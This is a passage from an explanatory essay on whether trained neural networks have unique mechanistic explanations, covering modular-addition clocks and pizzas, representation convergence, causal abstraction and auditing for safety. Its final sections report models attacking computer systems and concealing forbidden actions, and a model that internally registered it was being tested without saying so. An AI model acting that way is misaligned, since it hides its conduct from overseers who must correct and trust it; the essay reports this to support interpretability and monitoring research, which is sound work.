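3. Double the angle of that line to get A + B. The network can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units can produce an absolute value.
4. Score each candidate answer by how well its angle matches.

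The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at 15°, and that of 6 and 7 at 195°, the opposite end of the same line. Doubling either angle gives 30°, so both sums come out as 1. But the first midpoint is close to the center and the second is close to the edge. The score reflects this distance:

score = |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The first factor is 0.26 for 10 and 3 and 0.97 for 6 and 7. It is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the center, so the method gives the same result for both pairs, even though their sums are 8 and 10. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. With 59 numbers on a circle, 0 and 29 are almost opposite if consecutive numbers are one step apart, but adjacent if consecutive numbers are two steps apart.

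### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

The two formulas predict different scores even when they give the same answer. The right answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs in the pizza formula but not in the clock formula. The algorithms also differ in how the scores respond to a small change in each input's position. Averaging weights both inputs equally, so the response is the same for both, whereas multiplication generally makes the responses differ. Zhong and colleagues turned these predictions into two measures and applied them to one network of each type.

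| Test | Fixed attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the responses to the two inputs (1 = identical) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Variation in the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles left in place | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle left in place, the fixed-attention network got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula also explained about 99% of the variation in the scores this network produced from a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. This is strong evidence about what the network computes. However, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle doubling by running every possible input, which doesn't explain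 how the layer does it.

To test which training choices produce which algorithm, "The Clock and the Pizza" mixed fixed and standard attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly fixed attention learned the pizza algorithm and those with mostly standard attention learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of standard attention to switch to the clock algorithm. Some networks seemed to be hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas.

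Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers passed the strict test for circular positions. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left those networks for later study, so the contrast between clocks and pizzas applies to a minority of the networks they trained.

### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders by using each one to narrow down the possibilities. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

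A unit in one of these networks can narrow down the answer in a similar way. It responds to a wave with a certain frequency, which is the number of times the wave repeats over the full range of numbers. When the numbers wrap around at 66, a wave that repeats 11 times has the same height at all numbers with the same remainder on division by 6, so a unit that is active only near the wave's peaks picks out certain remainders. When the numbers wrap around at 67, which is prime, the pattern of remainders is only approximate, but the unit still picks out the numbers near the peaks. Units with other frequencies pick out other sets, and the right answer is the number that belongs to all of them.

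McCracken and colleagues proved that an idealized network needs few frequencies. When numbers wrap around at 59, five frequencies chosen at random are enough to give a 90% chance that the right answer scores more than 10% above every wrong one. When they wrap around at 5,900, nine are enough. In trained clocks, pizzas and simpler networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the range. Replacing the first-layer units with fitted waves usually did not reduce accuracy. When the numbers wrapped around at 66, the networks favored frequencies that divide 66 exactly.

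This reply is compatible with the original finding. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a standard method of searching a network of links, which a programmer can write with different data structures. Their description is loose enough to cover both programs, but it leaves out what distinguishes them, which is whether the score depends on the difference between the inputs.

They trace much of the dispute to people confusing three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished: what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how its parts carry that out. But they place their own shared solution at the first level, where any two networks that solve the problem agree by definition. Their account still goes further than that, because its predictions about frequencies could have failed. For example, a network that had memorized a table of sums would not fit it.

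### Did the clock exist?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further in December and argued that networks with standard attention don't naturally learn clocks. In their model, each first-layer unit receives

cos(A + φ) + cos(B + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are fixed shifts. If the two shifts are equal, this becomes

cos φ (cos A + cos B) − sin φ (sin A + sin B)

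The unit then depends only on the sum of the two positions, which is twice the midpoint used in the pizza algorithm. If the shifts are unrelated, the units together keep A and B separate. Neither case produces the clock's single point at angle A + B.

They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and found that the shifts were mostly equal under both fixed and standard attention. The patterns of shifts in those two designs were 0.03 apart on a distance measure, and each was at least 0.17 from the pattern in a design that reads the two numbers side by side. They also examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the units for the frequency they examined formed the flat disc expected of the pizza mechanism.

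This is good evidence that the clean clock was an idealization, but the two kinds of network still differ. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied Zhong and colleagues' measure of how the scores respond to each input, the two designs were 0.78 apart, compared with 1.35 for the most dissimilar designs. In the text they describe the two designs as very close under all metrics, but in their table they label this gap a very strong difference. Some units in the networks with standard attention also had an extra term that depends on A + B, as in a clock. Standard attention therefore seems to make a mostly pizza-like computation somewhat more like a clock.

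They also argue that all four designs share a deeper algorithm, because each maps the pair of angles (A, B) to the single angle A + B. For numbers placed on a circle, that map is modular addition, so this similarity shows little more than that the networks get the sums right.

Even networks of the same design learn different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved that in two-layer networks, frequencies compete within each unit during training and the random starting weights determine which one dominates. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) had reached a similar conclusion for a wider set of mathematical tasks. The networks learned mechanisms from a single family, but which ones a given network learned was arbitrary.

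Whether a clock and a pizza are "the same" therefore depends on the level of description.

| Level | Comparison of a clock and a pizza |
|---|---|
| Answers | The same for every input |
| Overall strategy | The same: several frequencies narrow down the answer |
| Steps within one frequency | Partly different, though less than first thought |
| Frequencies | Vary even between runs of one design |
| Weights | Different |

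The first row is enough for predicting the answers. Someone who wants to edit a network or look inside it for faults needs the third and fourth rows, where a finding from one network may not apply to another.

### Taxi drivers that behave identically

Modular addition is unusual because training can cover every possible input. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) studied networks that behave identically only under certain conditions. Each network was a policy, a rule for choosing the next action of a simulated taxi that must deliver passengers before it runs out of fuel. They trained 100 policies from different random seeds to imitate the same expert.

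Passengers appear at random places, so a few trial runs can't prove that two policies behave alike. Gross and colleagues instead used a program that follows every situation a policy can reach and compares the results exactly. Over a shift of five jobs, 82 of the 100 policies behaved identically and always finished. Identical behavior is a stricter condition than Breiman's, which requires only that models have about the same error.

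They then ranked ten inputs, such as fuel and location, by how strongly a small change in each would affect a policy's output. The rankings differed, but only slightly among the 21 policies whose rankings they printed. In those, a flag called "done" always came first, followed by the same three inputs in varying order. If this flag only marks the end of a shift, it can't help a taxi choose its next move, and the rankings may be poor evidence of how the policies work.

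Lengthening the shift gave the clearer result. Gross and colleagues took five of the policies and calculated the chance that each would finish all its jobs.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
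| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

These policies had agreed only in the situations their test covered, like the fine-tuned BERT models that scored alike on ordinary sentences but differently on HANS. Gross and colleagues conclude that the internal differences showed up as different behavior. That must be true in the broad sense that different behavior requires different functions. But the experiment doesn't show that the importance rankings predict which policy fails first, so it gives no reason to trust the rankings as a warning.

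### Evidence that networks converge

Other researchers have found that separately trained networks have a lot in common. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different starting weights to accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each unit in one network, they looked for the unit in another whose activity correlated most strongly with it across a large set of images. In the first layer, these correlations ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3, so some features appeared in both networks and others in only one. The matches were best in the first layer and worst in the fourth.

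Some units had no match in another network because the networks divided features among their units differently. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent faces where another uses five. They found that groups of units often covered the same range of patterns in different networks even though the individual units did not match, a similarity that comparing single units would miss.

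Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different designs, data and goals are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input. Since these numbers aren't comparable between networks, they compared which inputs each network treats as similar. For each input, they listed its nearest neighbors in each of two networks and calculated the share that the lists had in common. If both lists for a photograph contain ten neighbors and four appear on both, its score is 0.4.

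Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than those that did badly. They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it placed close together matched the pictures a vision model placed close together.

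They offer three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer to choose from. Networks also tend toward simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. Finally, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. D'Amour had argued the reverse in the comment on Breiman, that more flexible models have more ways to reach the same accuracy. The argument from size also assumes a single best representation. If several are equally good, a larger network can express all of them, and something else, such as the tendency toward simple solutions, would have to determine which one it learns.

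### Tests of the Platonic hypothesis

Similarity scores can rise for reasons unrelated to convergence. Larger networks can get higher scores by chance, and they have more layers to compare. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 24-layer one gives 288 pairs of layers, and the best score among them will tend to be higher than the best among fewer pairs. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the inputs to estimate the scores unrelated representations would get.

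*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after the correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs largely stopped rising with model size, while measures based on nearest neighbors kept rising. As models grew, they became more alike in which inputs were neighbors, but not in how far apart those neighbors were.

Two models can agree about which items are neighbors and still differ greatly in how they arrange them overall. Both may place dogs next to wolves and cars next to trucks, while one puts the animals far from the vehicles and the other puts them close. Huh and colleagues' main measure would not detect this difference.

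The correction is disputed. In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the whole-arrangement trend can disappear because of how the correction treats the best score over many layers. They conclude that convergence of the whole arrangement remains an open question. They also point out that the Platonic claim concerns one of the strictest kinds of agreement, but the evidence for it came from one of the loosest kinds, neighbor overlap.

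The neighbor result has survived these tests, which is enough to show that capable models share some structure, but it is less clear what they share. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, since models could also come to share spurious correlations. Models trained on the same kinds of photographs and text might well share such correlations.

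### Similar representations and different algorithms

Even perfect agreement between representations would not show that two networks use the same algorithm. The clock and pizza algorithms both start by placing the numbers on circles. Someone who compared only those positions could find a perfect match and miss the later steps, where the measured differences arise.

Conversely, a comparison of neighbors could rate Braun and colleagues' network with the elephant-shaped hidden values as very different from an ordinary one, although both multiply the input by two tables of weights. Researchers also use learned dictionaries to break hidden values into simpler parts, and a further question about representations is whether the features in these dictionaries recur across seeds.

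To compare algorithms, researchers have to work out the steps inside each network, for example by removing parts and checking which answers change, as Zhong and colleagues did with the circles. Researchers can disagree about those steps. McCracken and colleagues recount that Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks that combine permutations do so by multiplying matrices, while another group studied networks trained under identical conditions and concluded that the networks sort the permutations into subsets.

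## Whether one trained network has one correct explanation, 2023 to 2026

The two groups that disagreed about how networks combine permutations could read every weight in the networks they studied. The Rashomon effect can't settle such a dispute, because it concerns different models, and here the model is fixed. A researcher can record every value inside a trained network, switch off a unit, or copy its value from one run into another. Breiman's analyst often can't open nature's black box, and nobody could do these things with the disease behind his hepatitis data.

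Even so, more than one explanation can survive, as Méloux and colleagues found on very small networks.

### Two ways to build an explanation

Méloux and colleagues sort the field's methods into two strategies. One, which they call "where-then-what," begins with a search for a circuit. The researcher runs the circuit without the rest of the network and measures its error, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's. A perfect circuit has an error of zero. The researcher then interprets each unit in the circuit, for example as a logic gate that returns 1 when both of the values it receives are 1. To be valid, the interpretation must be consistent. If the researcher reads the incoming values as 0s and 1s and applies the proposed gate, the result must match the 0 or 1 read from the unit itself.

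The "what-then-where" approach starts with an algorithm and searches the network for the places that hold the algorithm's intermediate values. Its test for a match comes from causal abstraction, the idea that an algorithm describes a network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

Suppose a network sees four symbols and must answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A candidate algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the two results. For A A B C, only the left pair matches, so the answer is no. For A B C C, the left pair doesn't match. If we copy that left result into the run on A A B C, the algorithm now has two failed matches and answers yes. The researcher makes the same swap in the network, by copying the hidden values that supposedly hold the left result. If the network also switches to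 yes, it has passed one test. The overall score is

interchange accuracy = (swaps after which network and algorithm agree) / (all swaps tried)

A score of 1 means that the algorithm predicts the result of every swap.

### Counting the explanations of one network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Each network had two hidden layers of three units, so a computer could list every circuit. The researchers also listed 56 logical formulas, up to three levels deep, that compute XOR. They report detailed results for two of the networks.

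| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 | 59 |
| Valid interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Algorithms tested | 2 | 56 |
| Algorithms with a perfect interchange score | 2 | 4 |

The two algorithms that passed in the first network did so in 159 different placements between them.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 under what-then-where. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one placement of one algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

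Méloux and colleagues then trained a larger network on a more realistic task, telling handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't search the whole network, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### What the counts include

Some of these explanations differ very little. For one circuit in the second network, Méloux and colleagues print all 24 valid interpretations, which assign gates to four hidden units and the output. These fall into six groups of four. Interpretations in the same group agree on the value of every unit for any given input, and their gates differ only in their outputs for combinations of values that never occur in the circuit.

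The six groups differ only in where the line between 0 and 1 falls. Each hidden unit in this circuit has three distinguishable levels of activity, but a logic gate has only two outputs, so the researcher must merge two of the levels. A description that kept all three levels would replace the six groups with one. At least for this circuit, the ambiguity comes from describing the units as logic gates, not from anything hidden in the network.

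The number of perfect circuits can also overstate the number of rival explanations. A circuit is perfect if it can do the job alone, but a network may have several parts that can each do so. A full explanation would then list all of those parts. These points reduce the counts, but not to one. For example, the four algorithms with perfect scores in the second network passed a test of cause and effect, not just a test of consistency.

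Evidence from language models suggests that larger networks have the same problem as tiny ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, controlled changes to the inputs led the search procedure to return circuits that had different parts but were interchangeable. In three families of language model, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of each group of neurons that a standard demonstration would report as responsible for an answer. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

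That study also found that the conclusion about a neuron can depend on how the researcher removes it. One method sets the neuron's value to zero, and another replaces it with a value from a different input. The two methods gave completely different results for the same neurons. Researchers who claim that a circuit is necessary therefore need to specify how they removed it.

### When any algorithm fits

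In the example with four symbols, the researcher needed to find the hidden values that hold the left result. But a network may spread that result across several units. Suppose p is the left result, q is the right result, and two units hold p + q and p − q. Neither unit holds p, but half the sum of their values is p. The researcher can compute p this way, swap it, and convert back. The rule for converting hidden values into the algorithm's values is called an alignment map, and this one is linear because it only adds and scales.

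Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that under five assumptions, a suitable map exists between any network and any algorithm that solves the same task:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
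2. Different inputs always produce different hidden values in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the hidden values leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that the hidden values identify the input. A flexible enough map can therefore recover the input from them, compute the algorithm's intermediate values, and store those values in separate places. After a swap, it can produce hidden values that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The algorithm then passes every test, but the map has performed the algorithm's computation.

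Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. Their language task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The candidate algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks one. They tested models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learned the task. With flexible maps, the algorithm reached a perfect interchange score even in models with random weights. An untrained model can't have learned to work out who receives the mango, so the score isn't evidence of how the model works.

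A perfect map may be hard to find even if it exists. In a task like the one with four symbols, one candidate algorithm copied the first symbol and worked out the rest in a single step. It scored about 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the flexible maps were too small. The language maps also scored low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on sentences with names absent from the maps' training data. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names, so testing on new names is a simple way to catch this kind of failure.

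Linear maps gave more sensible scores, which rose as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, although they sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues suspect that this favors linear maps but say they can't justify the intuition formally. Their result shows that a study using linear maps depends on an assumption about how networks store information, which the interchange score can't test by itself, but it doesn't refute such studies. Restricting the map would not remove all ambiguity, since Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms with perfect scores using only cut-offs on the activity of small groups of units.

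### Swaps that open an unused path

A linear map can also mislead. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda warned that a swap can activate a "dormant pathway", a route through the network that ordinary inputs don't use. Méloux and colleagues discuss the resulting dispute as a test of what explanations are for.

A made-up network with three hidden values shows how this can happen. The right answer is always 1 or −1. A and C both equal the right answer, B is 0 for every ordinary input, and

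output = C + 2B

A has no effect on the output. Suppose a researcher suspects that the network stores its answer in the sum A + B. In a run where the answer is −1, A is −1 and B is 0. The researcher changes the sum from −1 to 1, its value in a run with the opposite answer, and keeps the difference A − B the same. A becomes 0 and B becomes 1, and the change in B raises the output by 2, from −1 to 1. The reverse swap changes the output from 1 to −1.

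Every swap gives the predicted answer, but in ordinary runs the network uses C to produce its answer. The swaps work by pushing B to a value it never normally has. Setting both A and B to zero would expose the mistake, because the network would still answer every ordinary input correctly.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended the method in a 2024 reply. They argued, among other things, that an explanation found this way still lets researchers predict and control the network's behavior. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is resolved once each side states its goal. That is fair to both sides, since the explanation in the example correctly predicts the result of the swap but is wrong about ordinary runs. Being right about ordinary runs still matters to anyone who wants to remove a behavior, because deleting A and B would not change this network's answers.

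### Two accounts of permutation networks

The dispute about permutations shows in more detail how researchers can test rival explanations. A permutation is a reordering, and five items have 120 possible permutations. The networks receive two permutations and must return the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

In Chughtai and colleagues' account, the network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with each possible answer. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives a rival account based on subsets called cosets, such as the set of all permutations that move item 1 to position 5.

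One unit can test whether the answer is in that subset. The five positions have the codes 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The first permutation moves item 1 to some position, and the unit receives that position's code. The second permutation moves an item from some position to position 5, and the unit receives the starting position's code with the sign reversed. The two numbers cancel exactly when the positions are the same, which means item 1 ends up in position 5. If they don't cancel, the network can rule out every answer in the subset. There are 25 pairs of an item and a position, and the tests for all of them together leave only one answer.

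A ReLU unit replaces negative sums with zero, so it misses some cases where the numbers don't cancel. A second unit with the signs reversed can detect those cases. Stander and colleagues checked this explanation by altering 128 trained networks.

| Change to the network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the numbers for the first and second permutations | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one permutation's numbers | 0% |
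| Reverse the signs of both | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

The last change also lowered the loss. The coset account predicts this because an absolute value preserves the size of both positive and negative sums, but Stander and colleagues argued that matrix multiplication gives no reason to expect it. When they removed the units that did not fit the coset pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. Chughtai and colleagues had also reported that removing parts supported their own account, so removal tests alone were not enough to choose between the two accounts.

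### A test by proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried a different test. They reasoned that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. Their method works as follows:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealized version of the network.
2. Calculate how far the right answer's score is above every wrong answer's score in the idealized version.
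3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could change that gap.
4. Count the inputs for which the gap in step 2 is larger than the possible change in step 3. The real network must be right about all of them.

If the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealized network, and its lead in the real network can be at most 3 points smaller, the real network also gives the right answer. If the explanation is poor, the idealized network differs too much from the real one to guarantee this.

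Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five items. The coset account guaranteed only that each network's accuracy was at least 0%, which is true of any network. The matrix account did not fully explain the computation because it did not specify what the ReLU units do.

They then found a structure that both groups had missed. In the networks for four items, for example, the matrices rearrange the four corners of a tetrahedron, and a unit's value depends only on where one corner goes. The unit therefore uses the matrix's entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It also has the same value for every permutation that sends that corner to the same place, and those permutations form one of the subsets that Stander and colleagues had observed.

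With this account, the guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. Computing the guarantee took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair of permutations. The account also explains an older puzzle about why networks learn one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another family of the same size. The common family moves a set of five points and needs at least 25 units, while the rare one moves a set of ten and needs at least 100.

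However, the new account gave no guarantee for about half of the networks, and Wu and colleagues found specific ways in which many of these networks departed from it. A failed guarantee is also weak evidence against an explanation, since the calculation may have been based on overly pessimistic assumptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this could have happened with the coset account.

They also cast doubt on the earlier interventions. When they made the same changes to a network that could not fit the coset account, the results were qualitatively similar. The absolute-value result had looked like the best evidence for cosets because a rival account did not predict it, but a mechanism that neither side had considered could also produce it.

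This case gives some support to the view that a network has a single explanation, because two apparent rivals turned out to be incomplete descriptions of the same units. It also gives some reason to doubt the tests, since both groups had evidence that looked convincing but neither had found the full mechanism.

### Criteria for choosing

The permutation dispute supports a common reply to non-uniqueness, that explanations can be compatible descriptions at different levels. The clock and pizza algorithms likewise share an overall strategy but differ in some steps. Méloux and colleagues accept this reply in general, but they designed their study to exclude it by fixing the goal and the kind of simplification. The six groups of readings show that, even with this precaution, explanations can still differ in ways that matter little.

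Another reply is that researchers need stricter criteria, such as simplicity. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is reason enough to reject a completely different account. The size of the smallest circuit also depends on the passing score the researcher sets. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) shows that this size can change during training while accuracy stays the same.

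A more demanding standard would require an explanation to also account for the parts it leaves out. The explanation in the example with A, B and C would fail because it leaves out C. Testing on new inputs would catch maps that have memorized names. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi argued in 2025 for judging explanations by several virtues taken from the philosophy of science. They considered proofs like those of Wu and colleagues promising because they reflect many of these virtues. Combining criteria should eliminate many bad explanations, but nobody has shown that it always leaves exactly one. Physicists still use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities and make identical predictions.

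A third reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it predicts what will happen when someone changes the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls support for intervention a key virtue of mechanistic explanations, because knowing which parts produce a behavior helps people change it. This standard is reasonable, but it has to specify which changes an explanation must predict, since the account based on A + B predicts the effects of swaps perfectly but predicts the effects of deletions badly.

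Researchers could also report what the surviving explanations have in common, much as model class reliance describes an input's importance across good models. The claim that a unit matters is safer if the unit appears in every perfect circuit than if it appears in half of them. But nobody can list all the circuits in a large network, and a search that finds only a few may make the circuits look more alike than they are.

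### What a claim of safety can rest on

Suppose an auditor finds a circuit that makes a language model refuse requests for help with weapons, and concludes that the model is safe. This conclusion assumes that the circuit produces the refusals and that nothing else in the model will produce help with weapons. The auditor can test the first claim by altering the circuit. A perfect match between the circuit and the model on the auditor's test requests doesn't support the second claim, because another part of the model may become active only on other requests.

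Redundancy causes a similar problem when someone tries to remove a dangerous ability. If three circuits can each produce the behavior and an auditor finds and disables only one, the other two can still produce it.

Some replies to non-uniqueness help with these claims more than others. Showing that two explanations are compatible doesn't help much if they differ at the level that matters. For example, "The model recognizes dangerous requests and refuses" is compatible with a mechanism that detects danger and with one that detects a few words, but only the first would catch a dangerous request in unfamiliar language.

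A proof is a stricter test and gives a guarantee, but the one by Wu and colleagues covers 14,400 pairs of permutations, each with a known right answer. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could list, and "harmless" is much harder to define than the right answer to a permutation problem.

If the goal is only prediction, the auditor can make a narrower claim, for example that a certain internal signal preceded 95% of the harmful answers in a test. People can check that claim without agreeing on a full explanation. Like any test score, though, it may not hold for kinds of input that the test did not include. Reading a model's internals can therefore give good evidence that a particular danger is present, but much weaker evidence that there is no danger.

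### From full explanation to useful tools

Some of the largest interpretability teams have moved toward this narrower kind of claim. Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, as Neel Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team now tries to solve specific safety problems directly and measures its progress by experiment.

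Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output may reveal less. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behavior.

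One of the new tools translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a list of hidden values into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the values from the description alone. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

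The training rewards accurate reconstruction, but does not explicitly reward true descriptions. Different descriptions might allow equally good reconstructions, so the method has its own version of the uniqueness problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore check the audit findings with independent methods. This is the right precaution because agreement between methods with different weaknesses is better evidence than a high score on either one. Lindsey reports that Anthropic bases monitors for deployed models on tools of this kind, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

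Some researchers are still hopeful about full explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If networks mixed concepts arbitrarily, many different mixtures would work almost equally well, and the neurons would reveal little. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the design of one image network, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He presents his claim about networks in general as a working hypothesis.

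If Cammarata is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons and make fewer arbitrary choices about how to divide it into parts. But readable neurons would not guarantee a unique explanation. In the XOR networks, Méloux and colleagues interpreted each neuron as a single logic gate, and thousands of interpretations still passed.
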